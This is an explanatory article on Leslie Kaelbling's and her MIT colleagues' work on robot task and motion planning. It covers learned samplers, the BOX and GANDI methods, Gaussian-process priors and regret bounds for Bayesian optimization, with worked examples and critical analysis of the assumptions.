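# Leslie Kaelbling's work on Bayesian optimization and learned samplers for robot planning

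## Why robot planning is slow and what learning can supply

Leslie Pack Kaelbling is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on robots that plan, learn and reason about uncertainty. Between 2017 and 2021, she and four MIT colleagues published papers on making robot planners faster by learning from experience. In all of them, the planner still searches for the plan, and learning changes which grasps, positions and movements it tries first. Beomjoon Kim led the work on guiding planners with the record of past problems, and Zi Wang led the work on Gaussian processes (a statistical tool explained below), some of it jointly with Caelan Garrett. Tomás Lozano-Pérez co-wrote all of the papers except *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior* (2018), which is by Wang, Kim and Kaelbling.

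### Picking one object off a crowded shelf

Task and motion planning means finding both a sequence of actions and the continuous values (grasps, positions, paths) that make each action possible. The two depend on each other. Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, give the example of a robot that must put a pot on a stove burner. A planner that ignores geometry will choose "go to the pot, pick it up, carry it over, put it down" and then look for a grasp, a resting position and paths. If a kettle is already on the burner, no values will work, and the robot needs a different sequence that moves the kettle first.

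A much smaller task shows where the time goes. In *Learning to guide task and motion planning using score-space representation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a simulated two-armed robot reaches for a box on a desk or a bookshelf, among as many as 20 obstacles. The planner first chooses a grasp from 81 candidates for each arm. Then it solves for joint angles that put the hand there. A hand's position and orientation take six numbers to specify and each arm has seven joints, so a reachable grasp usually has a family of joint-angle solutions, while a grasp that is out of reach or blocked by the shelf has none. Finally, the planner searches for a collision-free path from the arm's current position to the chosen one. A common method is to draw arm positions at random, discard those that hit something, and connect the rest until they form a path from start to goal.

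Picking a grasp takes almost no computation. Searching for a path takes a lot, and it takes the most when no path exists. Motion planning is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory growing polynomially in the problem's size. Exact algorithms exist, but Garrett and colleagues point out that the two most widely used families of methods cannot identify infeasible problems. Many random-sampling methods guarantee that if a path exists and the gaps are not too tight, the chance of missing it shrinks to zero as the search goes on. If no path exists, the search runs until a time limit stops it.

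Suppose a successful path search takes one second, a failed one runs until a ten-second time limit, and one grasp in five leads to a path. A planner choosing grasps at random will fail four times on average before it succeeds, so it will spend forty seconds on failed searches and one on the successful search. Kim and colleagues had this problem when their robot had to carry a large object through a narrow door to a table in the next room. Drawing at random from a library of 1,000 choices taken from solutions to earlier problems was slower than planning without a library, because many stored choices were impossible in the new scene and slow to rule out. To benefit from past solutions, the planner needs some way to predict which choices will work in the new scene.

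Longer tasks have many more possible plans. In another of their problems, the robot packs five boxes into a room with a narrow entrance, which takes five picks and five placements. With only ten options per step, there would be 10<sup>10</sup> possible sequences, and each further box would multiply that by a hundred. A box left near the door can make every later placement impossible. Since the robot may not move a box again, the planner can try many arrangements of the later boxes before it goes back and changes the early placement. This is why worst-case planning time generally grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A planner that happens to try good options early avoids most of this search, so learning which options to try first could save time.

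An unaided planner gets no better at this with practice, because it starts afresh on every problem instance (one particular scene and goal). Researchers had tried for years to store old solutions and adapt them, mostly on simpler motion problems. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot reaching past a cup for an object. If the cup moves by 2 cm, the robot needs a qualitatively different path, and adjusting the old one will not produce it. Other parts of a solution carry over better between scenes. Approaching from the side tends to work on a shelf, and approaching from above tends to work on an open table, wherever exactly the clutter stands. They therefore proposed predicting only a solution constraint, which fixes some of a plan's choices, such as the grasp, and leaving the rest to the planner. Their algorithm, BOX, decides which constraint to try next.

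### Samplers

A planner can choose a grasp from a list of 81, but positions on a table are continuous, so it needs a sampler, a procedure that proposes values to try. Without further knowledge, the sampler draws uniformly from all allowed values. In *Guiding the search in continuous state-action spaces*, Kim, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) explain that when a planner can list every action, a perfect estimate of the remaining distance to the goal guides it there directly. With continuous actions, the planner can use that estimate only to rank the values the sampler has proposed. If one placement in a thousand leads to the goal, a uniform sampler needs a thousand draws on average to find one, however good the estimate.

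They also argue that a planner can tolerate a learned sampler's mistakes, because it checks each proposal and keeps searching when one fails. That seems right as long as the sampler has some chance of drawing every value that a plan might need, since further search can't find a placement that the sampler never proposes.

A planner also needs alternatives that differ enough for one to work when the best value is infeasible. Wang, Garrett and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* that the best grasp for pouring may be one that the arm cannot reach where the cup stands.

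### Predicting the score of an untried option

Each trial is slow, so a planner should learn as much as possible from it, including what it implies about options not yet tried. A score function gives a number for how well a choice works in a given problem instance (a shorter path might earn a higher score). This function is unknown before any trial. A Gaussian process represents that uncertainty as a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. It is defined by a mean for every point and a kernel, a function that gives how strongly the values at two points are expected to vary together. The prior is whatever one assumes about the score function before observing any of its values.

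Take two similar side grasps, A and B. Suppose the prior gives each a mean score of 5 and a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2), with a covariance of 3.2 between them, which is a correlation of 0.8. The planner tries A, and A scores a disappointing 2. The prediction for B becomes:

- new mean of B = 5 + (3.2 / 4) × (2 − 5) = 2.6
- new variance of B = 4 − 3.2² / 4 = 1.44

A scored 3 points below expectation, so B's mean drops by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points, and B's standard deviation shrinks from 2 to 1.2 although nobody has tried B. If the covariance had been −3.2, as it might be for two grasps that rarely work in the same scene, B's mean would have risen to 7.4 with the same reduction in variance. With zero covariance, A's score would not change the estimate for B. Noise in the observed score weakens the update because its variance is added to the 4 in both denominators. With many options,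 the same method uses matrix inversions instead of divisions.

Bayesian optimization is the search for the maximum of a costly function by this means: update the prior after each trial, use the result to choose the next. One rule for choosing is the upper confidence bound, the predicted value plus an exploration weight ζ times its standard deviation. The option with the highest bound goes next. Let ζ be 1.96, and add a grasp from above, C, with a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 1.5 and no correlation with the others. C's bound is 6.94. Before the trial of A, B's bound was 8.92, comfortably ahead. Afterwards it is 4.95, and C goes next. A larger ζ favours options about which little is known, and with ζ at zero the planner always backs its current best guess. (Kim and colleagues also set ζ to 1.96, but a reader checking their worked example will find a bound of 0.83 for a mean of 0.5 and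 a variance of 0.33. They added the variance itself. Their formula gives about 1.63.)

Regret measures how well such a search is going. It is the gap between the best achievable score and the best score found so far. If C turns out to score 6 and B would have scored 3, regret is 4 after the first trial and 0 after the second. The best achievable score is the best among the options on offer, so a search through only bad grasps can reach zero regret without finding one that works. Regret is also tracked by trial and does not reflect how long each trial takes, which matters to a person waiting for the robot. A failure that uses up the whole time limit counts the same as one that the planner rules out at once.

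All of this depends on the covariances, and the 3.2 above was given without derivation. Standard kernels compute covariances from distance, assuming that nearby points have similar scores. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling consider this assumption very limiting for robots, whose problems involve abrupt jumps. For example, one placement may be fine while a neighbouring one is in collision. They instead estimate the mean and the kernel from scores on earlier problems, and prove a bound on the resulting regret.

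### What "learned prior" can mean

That estimate is a learned prior in the strict sense, meaning a distribution over score functions. For each option, it provides a predicted score and an uncertainty. Each trial in the current scene revises the predictions for all related options.

People also use the phrase for a distribution from which a planner draws its actions. GANDI, a method by Kim, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, trains a neural network that takes in the current state and outputs an action, such as where to set down the next box, without a score. Drawing an action takes little compute, since it needs only a single pass through the network, but a failed proposal doesn't affect the next draw from the same state.

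Wang, Garrett and colleagues (2018), in *Active model learning and diverse action sampling for task and motion planning*, use a learned measure of how different two actions are to give the planner variety. This measure is also a kernel, but it doesn't predict scores. A separate model picks out the actions likely to succeed, and the kernel is used to find the one among them least like those already tried. The robot learns which differences matter from the samples the planner rejects. The researchers assume that these samples are all alike in some important way, so when a rejected sample had looked very different from the earlier ones, they reduce the weight of the feature that made it look different.

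A guarantee for one of these objects does not apply to the others. For example, the regret bound concerns score functions and does not establish whether a neural network proposes good placements. Wang (2020), in *Robot learning with strong priors*, an MIT thesis advised by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, uses "prior" even more loosely to mean prior knowledge in general, including the structure that engineers give a robot's models before it learns anything.

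### Kaelbling's case for building some things in

Kaelbling's view of how much structure to give a robot starts from the difficulty of collecting data. In *The foundation of efficient robot learning*, Kaelbling (2020) argues that a general-purpose robot has to learn from acting in many real environments, and that such data are hard to collect because the situations vary so much. Her standard example is a robot that could make tea in anybody's kitchen. In a talk that same year, *Doing for robots what nature did for us*, Kaelbling (2020) rejected the two obvious ways to get one. She argued that a robot that learned everything by trial and error after delivery would ruin the kitchen, and that engineers are not clever enough to write the whole program by hand.

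She made the second point from experience. She and Lozano-Pérez had written most of such a system, which used no machine learning. It could move a can out of the way before putting a box in the can's place, or push an object too big to pick up, without anyone telling it the steps. But its models needed a lot of tweaking, which she judged unsustainable. She concluded that one should keep the architecture and learn the models.

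In the same talk, Kaelbling distinguishes two kinds of learning, and the papers include both. The first gathers facts about the world. A robot with a new pouring skill has to learn when the liquid will end up in the cup, which it cannot work out by reasoning alone. The work on pouring and scooping is of this kind. Kaelbling calls the second kind "learning to reason". The rules of Go already determine the best first move, so practice adds no information about the game, but it puts the information a player already has into a form that is quicker to use. Learning from past planning problems is mostly of the second kind, because the planner could in principle have found the right grasp unaided, given enough time.

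Her position has changed little since. Woods (2025) reports in a profile, *The Long Horizon of Robotics with MIT CSAIL Professor Leslie Kaelbling*, that she doubts any single method will solve the whole problem and thinks a robot's designers should exploit regularities of the physical world, such as that gravity points down and matter clumps together. According to the abstract of her April 2026 lecture, *The Role of Rationality in Modern Robotics*, systems trained end to end on data, with little built-in structure, have had great success in many domains, but researchers have begun to see "the limits of pure behavior learning" and many are bringing back search and explicit reasoning.

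In an interview with Sciascia (2026), *The role of rationality in modern robotics*, Kaelbling objected to setting learning against reasoning, because a robot can reason with models it has learned. Learning can also speed up the reasoning, by supplying shortcuts or by training small models to handle common cases. She would build in the basic structure, perhaps even elementary physics, and have the robot learn the detail. This doesn't prove that the balance she favours is right, and a system that learned new skills from data alone, and needed little of it, would count against her view. She said that if every new ability takes about as much additional data as the one before, the robot is not really generalizing.

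## Using past planning problems to decide what to try next

A robot that has reached for a box in a thousand scenes has a record of which grasps worked in each. BOX, which Kim and colleagues presented in 2017 and extended in 2018, uses such a record to choose which grasp to try first in a new scene and which to try next if that one fails.

### Describing a scene by what works in it

To use the record, the robot needs to tell which earlier scenes resemble the current one. Comparing camera images or lists of object positions is hard because the number, shapes and relevance of the objects change from scene to scene. For example, clutter on the desk doesn't matter if the box is on the bookshelf.

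Kim and colleagues instead describe a scene by how well each solution constraint in a fixed list scores in it, a representation they call score space. Two scenes are similar if the same constraints do well in both. If a grasp from above fails, for example, something is probably blocking the box from above, and the robot does not need to know whether the obstacle is a shelf or a lamp. Each score requires running the planner, so fully describing a new scene would usually take far longer than solving it. BOX therefore measures a few scores and predicts the others.

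Before it is given a new problem, the planner solves a set of training problems unaided. A program extracts a constraint from each solution, such as the grasp and the place where the robot stood, and adds it to a list. The planner then tries every constraint on the list in every training problem, and the scores form a matrix with one row per problem and one column per constraint. The average of each column becomes the prior mean for that constraint. The covariance between two columns measures how far the two constraints tended to succeed and fail together.

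In a new scene, BOX picks the constraint with the highest upper confidence bound, the planner plans with it, and BOX uses the score to revise its predictions for the rest. Let T be the constraints tried so far, with scores J<sub>T</sub>, and U the untried ones. With prior means μ and covariances Σ, the update is:

- new means of U = μ<sub>U</sub> + Σ<sub>UT</sub> Σ<sub>TT</sub><sup>−1</sup> (J<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>T</sub>)
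- new covariances of U = Σ<sub>UU</sub> − Σ<sub>UT</sub> Σ<sub>TT</sub><sup>−1</sup> Σ<sub>TU</sub>

When one constraint has been tried and the other has not, this reduces to the arithmetic for side grasps A and B. After a set number of trials, BOX returns the best plan it has found. A robot that only needs a workable plan can stop at the first success.

### An example with four grasps

Kim and colleagues illustrate BOX with a robot that can approach an object from the top, left, bottom or right. A grasp scores 1 if the planner finds a path and 0 if it doesn't. The means and correlations they describe imply these training scores:

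| Training problem | Top | Left | Bottom | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Top, left and right each have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/3. With ζ at 1.96, their bounds are 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.577 = 1.63. Bottom has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its bound is 1.23.

Suppose only bottom works in the new scene. BOX breaks the three-way tie at random and tries left, which fails. Left and bottom never worked in the same training problem, so their covariance is negative, at −1/6. Left scored 0.5 below its mean, so bottom's mean rises by 0.25 to 0.5. Its variance falls to 1/6, and its bound becomes 1.30. Left has no covariance with top or right, so both stay at 1.63. BOX breaks the tie again and tries right, which fails. Top and right had identical scores in all four training problems, so top's bound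 drops to 0. Bottom's is now 1.32, so BOX tries bottom and succeeds on its third attempt.

BOX does better in a scene where only left works. If it tries top first and fails, the value for right drops to 0 and the value for bottom rises to 1.30, but left is still highest at 1.63, so BOX tries it next.

The example also shows how a small record can lead to wrong predictions. After right fails, BOX predicts with no uncertainty that top will fail too, based on only four scenes. If top were the only grasp that worked, BOX would try it last. With more training problems, two grasps are less likely to agree perfectly. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that scores of 0 and 1 fit a Gaussian poorly, and their experiments use graded scores such as path length.

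A more basic weakness is that BOX uses the same prior for every scene, so it always tries the same constraint first (or one of several tied for first). A camera might show at once that the box is under a shelf, but BOX gets this information only from a failed grasp.

### Four simulated tasks

Kim and colleagues tested BOX on four tasks, comparing it with the unaided planner and with three other ways of choosing constraints from the same list. STATIC tries constraints in order of their average training score and ignores correlations. RAND picks at random. DOO (deterministic optimistic optimization), an existing search method, assumes that nearby constraints have similar scores. The last column of the table gives the number of scores needed to fill the matrix, which is the number of problems times the number of constraints.

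| Task | What the constraint fixes | Problems | Constraints | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp selection | arm and grasp | 1,800 | 162 | 291,600 |
| Grasp and base selection | grasp, and where the robot stands | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pick and place | grasp, placement, where the robot stands, and a waypoint for the doorway | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Conveyor unloading | where the robot stands to pick and to place | 468 | 400 | 187,200 |

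In grasp selection, BOX found a first workable plan about three times faster than STATIC and more than nine times faster than RAND or DOO. The distance between two grasps was a poor guide to whether both would work. When the robot also had to choose where to stand, BOX and STATIC were orders of magnitude faster than the other methods.

Comparing BOX with STATIC shows how much correlations help, because both methods use the same scores but only BOX uses correlations. BOX did better than STATIC on all four tasks, but only slightly in conveyor unloading. Kim and colleagues explain that any strategy that fills the room from the back towards the door does well there, so the average scores already identify good choices. Correlations help more when the right choice depends on the scene, such as when a box may be on a desk or a shelf.

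Each test problem came from the same random generator as the training problems, so the results don't show how BOX would do in an unfamiliar kind of scene. They also leave out the time spent scoring the training problems. If scoring one grasp takes a second on average, the 291,600 scores for grasp selection take 81 hours. If BOX then saves ten seconds per scene, it has to plan for about 29,000 scenes to save as much computing time as the scoring used. A warehouse robot may well meet that many, and many computers can share the scoring, but the preparation doesn't look worthwhile for a robot whose surroundings keep changing.

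A shorter list makes BOX faster. Kim and colleagues start with the constraint that has the best average score, then repeatedly add whichever solves the most training problems still unsolved. They break ties by average score, then by how much a constraint's score would reveal about the others. This cut the lists for the last three tasks to 41, 69 and 76 constraints. The time BOX spent on matrix inversion fell almost to zero, and planning time fell by a factor of about three in grasp and base selection and by less in the other two. Shortening the list uses the full score matrix, so it doesn't reduce the preparation work.

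BOX also assumes that one sequence of actions suits every problem, which isn't true even of making coffee if customers want different numbers of spoonfuls of sugar. And it is limited to the options on its list, but a robot clearing a path through clutter needs different placements each time, and no list of reasonable length will cover them. To handle such cases, Kim and colleagues suggested a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new ones.

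### Generating actions that are not on a list

Kim and colleagues used this approach in GANDI, which generates actions with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a pair of neural networks in which one generates examples and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves by learning to produce examples that the other network classifies as real.

Good examples are scarce because a solved packing problem with five boxes provides only five placements on the path to the solution, along with many more that the search tried and abandoned. The placements on the path are safe to imitate, since no solution passes through a dead end. An abandoned placement may have been bad, for example because it blocked the door, or it may have been good but followed by a bad one.

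Kim and colleagues estimate an importance weight for each action so that they can use the abandoned placements without knowing which were good. The weight is w(a) = p(a)/q(a), where p is the density of actions on solution paths and q is the density of actions under the original sampler. Suppose that 40% of successful placements are in the back corners, against 10% of all placements. A back-corner placement then has a weight of 4. If the front strip accounts for 6% of successful placements and 30% of all placements, a placement there has a weight of 0.2. GANDI trains the GAN on recorded actions resampled in proportion to their weights, so a given back-corner placement appears twenty times as often as a given front-strip placement.

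Counting placements by region becomes impractical when an action has many dimensions, so a neural network ŵ estimates the weights. Ideally it would minimize the squared error (ŵ − w)², averaged over q, but nobody knows w. Expanding the square and using w × q = p turns this error into:

(average of ŵ² over q) − 2 × (average of ŵ over p) + a constant

The recorded actions supply estimates of both averages, so the network can learn the weights without ever seeing a correct one.

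In a bin-packing test, the robot had five seconds to plan how to place five to eight objects in a 1 m by 0.3 m space. The planner solved about half of the problems with uniform sampling and more than 70% with GANDI. GANDI beat uniform sampling after 20 training episodes, while a plain GAN, trained only on successful placements, needed 50. On a harder task, stowing eight objects in bins that already held ten obstacles, both learned samplers did much better than uniform sampling. In a third task, the robot had to move objects aside to reach a target, and GANDI learned not to put them down in front of the target. With little training data, GANDI's results on this task were within the margin of error of the plain GAN's.

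The method needs more than the 20 episodes of data. There is no good measure of when to stop training a GAN, so Kim and colleagues tested the network from every epoch (one pass through the training data) on ten planning trials and kept the best one. For a hundred epochs, this would take a thousand extra planning runs.

### What the planner adds to a learned sampler

Kim and colleagues learn a sampler rather than a policy, which would select the robot's actions outright, because the planner can reject a sampler's bad proposals. Suppose a network proposes a workable action 80% of the time and the task takes ten steps. A policy that accepts every first proposal will finish with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, about 11%. GANDI's planner draws three actions at each state. If their errors are independent, at least one of the three works 99.2% of the time, and a planner that recognizes the bad ones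 has about a 92% chance of getting through all ten steps.

Their experiments do not test this, because they compare three samplers inside a planner and include no policy. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A network that is wrong about a scene may repeat the mistake in all three proposals, and GANDI has no other source of samples. *Primitive-based Truncated Diffusion for Efficient Trajectory Generation of Differential Drive Mobile Manipulators* (2026) points out that a planner can keep its guarantee of eventually finding a path by mixing learned samples with uniform ones. But this can be slow. If one draw in ten is uniform, a placement that uniform sampling finds once in a thousand draws may take ten thousand draws to find.

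The planner must also be able to detect bad proposals. In the simulations for BOX and GANDI, it had the exact shape and position of every object, so it could check for collisions reliably. Wang and colleagues rely on the same check when they build samplers from Gaussian process models of a skill. *DiMSam* (Fang, Garrett and colleagues, 2023), a later project with Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, addresses a harder problem, in which the robot had to open and close microwaves it had never seen, from a partial view and without a model of the door.

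DiMSam's sampler is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a plausible example remains. Fang and colleagues trained it on 101 simulated pushes of ten microwave doors. When the goal was to move a door to a given angle, it missed by 0.094 radians on average (about 5 degrees), compared with 0.127 for a network that outputs a single answer. The single-answer network also gives the planner no alternatives.

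Fang and colleagues then ran 15 trials of each task with the full planner. When an object blocked the microwave door, the planner found a plan every time, usually to move the object and then push the door. But only 60% of these plans closed the door when the simulated robot carried them out. In these trials, the system generated pushes freely and discarded those that seemed to leave the door open. When a classifier instead steered the diffusion model towards closing the door, the figure rose to 87%. On a task that also required putting an object inside the microwave, steering raised the success rate from 71% to 100%.

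Some of the failed pushes were too close to the hinge to move the door. The planner couldn't detect this because the sampler was also its only model of how the door would respond. A planner can correct a sampler's geometric mistakes using its own model of the geometry, but it can't correct mistakes about physics if the sampler is its only model of the physics.

### Acting without a planner

Critics of planning object to the models it requires. *ReinforceGen* (2025) notes that a motion planner needs to know what space every object occupies, and that some users may prefer a single policy that works directly from camera images. It also warns that such a policy's deviations compound over a long task. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) argues that planners with learned parts can be effective but have "a strong human design bias" that limits their performance.

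One way around this is to plan only during training. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents by Distilling Belief-Space Task and Motion Planners*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026) run a planner in a simulator with information that the robot will not have, and train a policy to imitate it. On tasks that required searching a building for information before acting, the policy succeeded more than 90% of the time, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) succeeded at most 5% of the time. The imitating policy also solved more than 75% of floorplans with more rooms than any it had trained on. This is good evidence that imitating a planner is an effective way to train a policy. It is weaker evidence about how much performance is lost by removing the planner afterwards, because the comparison is between two ways of training a policy.

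Other systems keep some of the search. *Policy-Guided Lazy Search with Feedback for Task and Motion Planning* (Khodeir, Sonwane and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned policy only to decide which actions the planner considers first. When the planner fails to find continuous values for an action, the system multiplies the policy's probability for that action by (successes + 1)/(attempts + 1) and rescales. If the policy gives 0.8 to picking up an object directly and 0.2 to moving an obstacle first, nine failed attempts at the direct pick lower its probability to 0.29, and the planner tries moving the obstacle. As in BOX, the system uses failures in the current scene to correct what it learned from earlier scenes. The method solved 37% more unseen problems within the time limit than existing planners.

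*Flow Motion Policy* (2026) needs even less search. Its network generates a batch of complete arm paths, and the system uses the first one without a collision. This method outperformed standard motion planners on problems outside its training data. For single movements, generating several candidates and checking them may be enough. *Learning Task and Motion Plans from Real Demonstrations with Hybrid Flow Matching* (2026) extends generation to whole tasks, producing the sequence of actions and their continuous values together.

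Kim's later work moved away from learning from planning records. Lee, Joo and colleagues, including Kim, argue in *Prime the search* (2025) that planning experience takes too long to collect. They prompt a language model for several possible sequences of actions, using a motion planner to identify which objects are in the way. If sampling can't turn any of these sequences into a working plan, a tree search continues from the states already explored. This avoids the time BOX needs for training and its restriction to a fixed sequence of actions. On six problems, the method outperformed both pure search and earlier planners based on language models.

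*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares a planner with a policy. The paper's system, which Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez helped to develop, gives a planner grasps proposed by a pretrained neural network and needs no robot training data. The policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>-DROID, turns images and instructions into movements and was fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. The planner succeeded in 98 of 165 trials and the policy in 55. The policy did better on simple tasks, with 27 successes in 40 trials to the planner's 22, but on tasks with several steps the planner succeeded 23 times and the policy 6.

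The planner had a larger lead in its developers' trials than in an outside team's. It led 28 to 9 out of 40 on the developers' robot, and 42 to 27 out of 75 when the outside team tested it on different tasks with its own robot. On a separate simulated benchmark, the planner succeeded in 46.1% of trials, more than any policy that had not trained on data from that simulator or a related one. The best policy that had trained on such data succeeded in 60.1%.

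Shen and colleagues traced the causes of 55 failures of their system in a further set of trials, and 31 came from bad grasps. The network had rated some of these grasps highly, and others came from a simple fallback sampler. The planner could reject a grasp while planning, but the robot then followed the plan without looking again. If an object slipped, the robot carried on, whereas the policy could detect the slip and retry. Replanning after each step would fix part of this problem.

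Combining the two approaches may fix more problems. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) improved a policy's results on long household tasks by having a motion planner drive the robot between locations. Shen and colleagues suggest the reverse, where a planner uses learned policies for individual skills such as opening a drawer. The planner would then need a model of when each skill works and what it changes, which engineers must either specify or have the robot learn.

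## Bayesian optimization when the prior must be estimated

BOX estimates its prior from earlier scenes, and with few scenes the estimate can be badly wrong. Standard proofs about Bayesian optimization avoid this problem by assuming the prior is correct. In practice, people usually choose a form for the kernel and fit its parameters to the scores collected so far. This is circular, because the fitted prior also determines which points are scored next. If an early fit wrongly predicts very low scores in one region, the search avoids that region and never collects the scores that would correct the fit. In 2018, Wang, Kim and Kaelbling called this circularity a chicken-and-egg dilemma and found little theoretical evidence that Bayesian optimization works when the prior has unknown parameters.

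### BOX's guarantee

Kim and colleagues also proved a regret bound for BOX in 2018, but they avoided the dilemma by treating the estimated Gaussian as the true one. They assume that the scores in a new scene come from a Gaussian with exactly the mean and covariance that BOX computed from its records. If ζ = √(2 log(1/δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after k trials is at most:

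2 √( 2 log(1/δ) × ( 2(c − σ²)ρ<sub>k</sub> / (k log(c/σ²)) + σ² ) )

Here c is an upper limit on the variance of any constraint's score, and ρ<sub>k</sub> is the maximum information gain, the most that k trials could reveal about all the scores. The planner's scores contain no noise, but the proof requires some, so Kim and colleagues treat a small part of the variance, σ², as noise.

If the constraints' scores are uncorrelated, ρ<sub>k</sub> grows in proportion to k and the bound never shrinks, because a trial of one constraint gives no information about the others. If the covariance comes from d underlying features, ρ<sub>k</sub> grows only like d log k, and the bound falls towards a small constant. Kim and colleagues set ζ to 1.96 in their experiments for a 95% confidence interval, but in this theorem that value corresponds to a δ of about 0.15, or a guarantee with about 85% probability.

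The number of training scenes doesn't appear in the bound. Four scenes give the same guarantee as 1,800 because the theorem assumes the estimate is correct in both cases.

### Estimating the prior first

Wang, Kim and Kaelbling dropped that assumption. Their method estimates the prior offline, from scores on N earlier functions, and then keeps it fixed while searching the new one. Nobody needs a prior to collect the offline data, which breaks the circle. (The work on pouring refits its kernel while collecting data, so this analysis doesn't cover it.)

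For a finite list of options, the method estimates the prior as the sample mean and covariance of the earlier scores, as BOX does. After t trials, it also updates the prior as BOX does, except that it multiplies the new covariances by (N − 1)/(N − t − 1).

An option's updated variance is the variance left in its score after predicting that score from those of the t options already tried. The prediction has t coefficients, all fitted to the same N earlier functions, so it partly fits chance variation and the remaining variance comes out too small. In the extreme case, a straight line fitted to two points leaves no error, however noisy the points are. With 11 earlier functions and five trials, the uncorrected variance is on average half of what it should be, so the correction factor is 2. With 1,800 functions, the factor is 1.003.

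The correction would not have helped in the example with four grasps. After two trials the factor is 3, but BOX's remaining variance for the top grasp was zero, so it stays zero when multiplied by 3. The theorem does not apply to such small records.

### How much to explore

An estimated prior also calls for more exploration, since the predicted means and variances may themselves be wrong. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling derive the exploration weight from the number of earlier functions:

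ζ<sub>t</sub> = (ι + √(2 log(3/δ))) / √(1 − 2√(log(6/δ)/(N − t)))

where ι = √( 6(N − 3 + t + 2√(t log(6/δ)) + 2 log(6/δ)) / (δN(N − t − 1)) ). The term ι allows for errors in the estimated means, and the denominator allows for variances that came out too low.

With δ = 0.1 and t = 5, √(2 log(3/δ)) is 2.61. For N = 50, ι is 1.37 and the denominator is 0.63, so the weight is (1.37 + 2.61)/0.63, or about 6.3. For N = 1,800, ι is 0.18 and the denominator is 0.95, so the weight is about 2.9. As N grows, the weight approaches 2.6. With only 50 earlier functions, the search should therefore give uncertainty more than twice as much weight as it would with a perfectly known prior.

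### The regret theorem

Suppose that N is at least 4 log(6/δ) + T + 2. For five trials and δ = 0.1, this means at least 24 earlier functions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret r<sub>T</sub> after T trials satisfies:

r<sub>T</sub> < η<sub>T</sub>(N) λ<sub>T</sub>, where λ<sub>T</sub>² = O(ρ<sub>T</sub>/T) + σ²

The first factor, η<sub>T</sub>(N), reflects errors in the estimated prior. As N grows, it falls towards a constant (about 5.2 for δ = 0.1), and its excess over that constant shrinks like 1/√(N − T). The second factor reflects what the search has learned about the new function. O(ρ<sub>T</sub>/T) means at most a constant times ρ<sub>T</sub>/T, which goes to zero if the options' scores are related closely enough. The same form of bound holds for probability of improvement, another rule for choosing the next trial, if an upper limit on the score is known.

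Regret falls to a constant proportional to the noise level σ, rather than to zero, because the earlier scores are noisy too. The sample covariance estimates the variance of the scores plus that of the noise, and the method never separates the two, so an option's estimated variance stays near σ² even when the trials have determined its true score. A robot that picks the option with the highest observed score may also be picking one that scored high because of noise, which can add as much as 4.3σ of regret at δ = 0.1. In the robot experiments, the planner used a fixed random seed, so repeating a trial would give the same score and this noise should matter little.

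The bound looks too good because it doesn't depend on M, the number of options. If the options have independent scores, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is almost no noise and a very large N, then for δ = 0.1 the theorem puts the regret after one trial below about 5.2 at least 90% of the time. But the best of a billion such scores is typically about 6, while the first trial scores 0 on average, so the regret exceeds 5.2 about 80% of the time. The bound as stated therefore can't hold for every list of options. The proof bounds the score of the best option as if someone had picked that option before knowing any scores.

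The proof also treats the tried options as fixed in advance, but the algorithm picks them using the estimated prior. It therefore favours options that happened to look better in the earlier data than they really are, so some of the circularity remains. A usual fix for the first problem is an exploration weight that grows slowly with the number of options. For lists as short as the robot's, the practical effect is probably small, since the best of 162 independent scores is typically only about 2.6.

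### Continuous choices

An object can be placed on a table in infinitely many ways, so no matrix can hold a score for each. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling's second theorem assumes that every score function is a weighted sum of K known basis functions, and that only the weights differ between problems. For example, a grasp's score might be w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> cos θ + w<sub>3</sub> sin θ, where θ is the angle of approach.

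Least squares determines an earlier function's weights from measurements at K or more suitable points. The method then computes the mean and covariance of the weights across the N functions and proceeds as before, with the same correction factor and convergence rate. The noise constant now depends on where the earlier measurements were taken, because badly placed points determine the weights poorly. The analysis also limits the number of trials to K. In the example, three noise-free trials at different angles would reveal the whole function anyway.

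### Do the assumptions fit robot planning?

The theorems assume that the new score function and all the earlier ones come from one Gaussian process. The simulated scenes share one random generator, but their scores aren't Gaussian, because every infeasible grasp gets the same low score. Suppose a grasp scores −2 in half of the scenes, for a path of length 2, and −10 in the other half, where it fails. Its mean is −6, a score it never gets, and its standard deviation is 4. With a weight of 2.6 on the standard deviation, its upper bound is 4.4, which would require a path of negative length.

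The method can still work well when the scores are not Gaussian. If the means and covariances are correct, the formula for the updated mean gives the best linear prediction from the scores observed so far. But the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold with its stated probability. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling warn that a real robot's scores may not come from a Gaussian process, and that their method might then damage the robot.

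Every earlier function can be measured at the same points if the list of points is finite, but this takes the planning time described for BOX. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling suggest filling in any missing scores with matrix completion, which assumes that a few underlying patterns explain the whole matrix. Their method still did well with 60% of the scores missing, though the proof assumes a full matrix. Missing scores might do more harm if most of them came from failed searches, because the filled-in scores would then tend to be too high.

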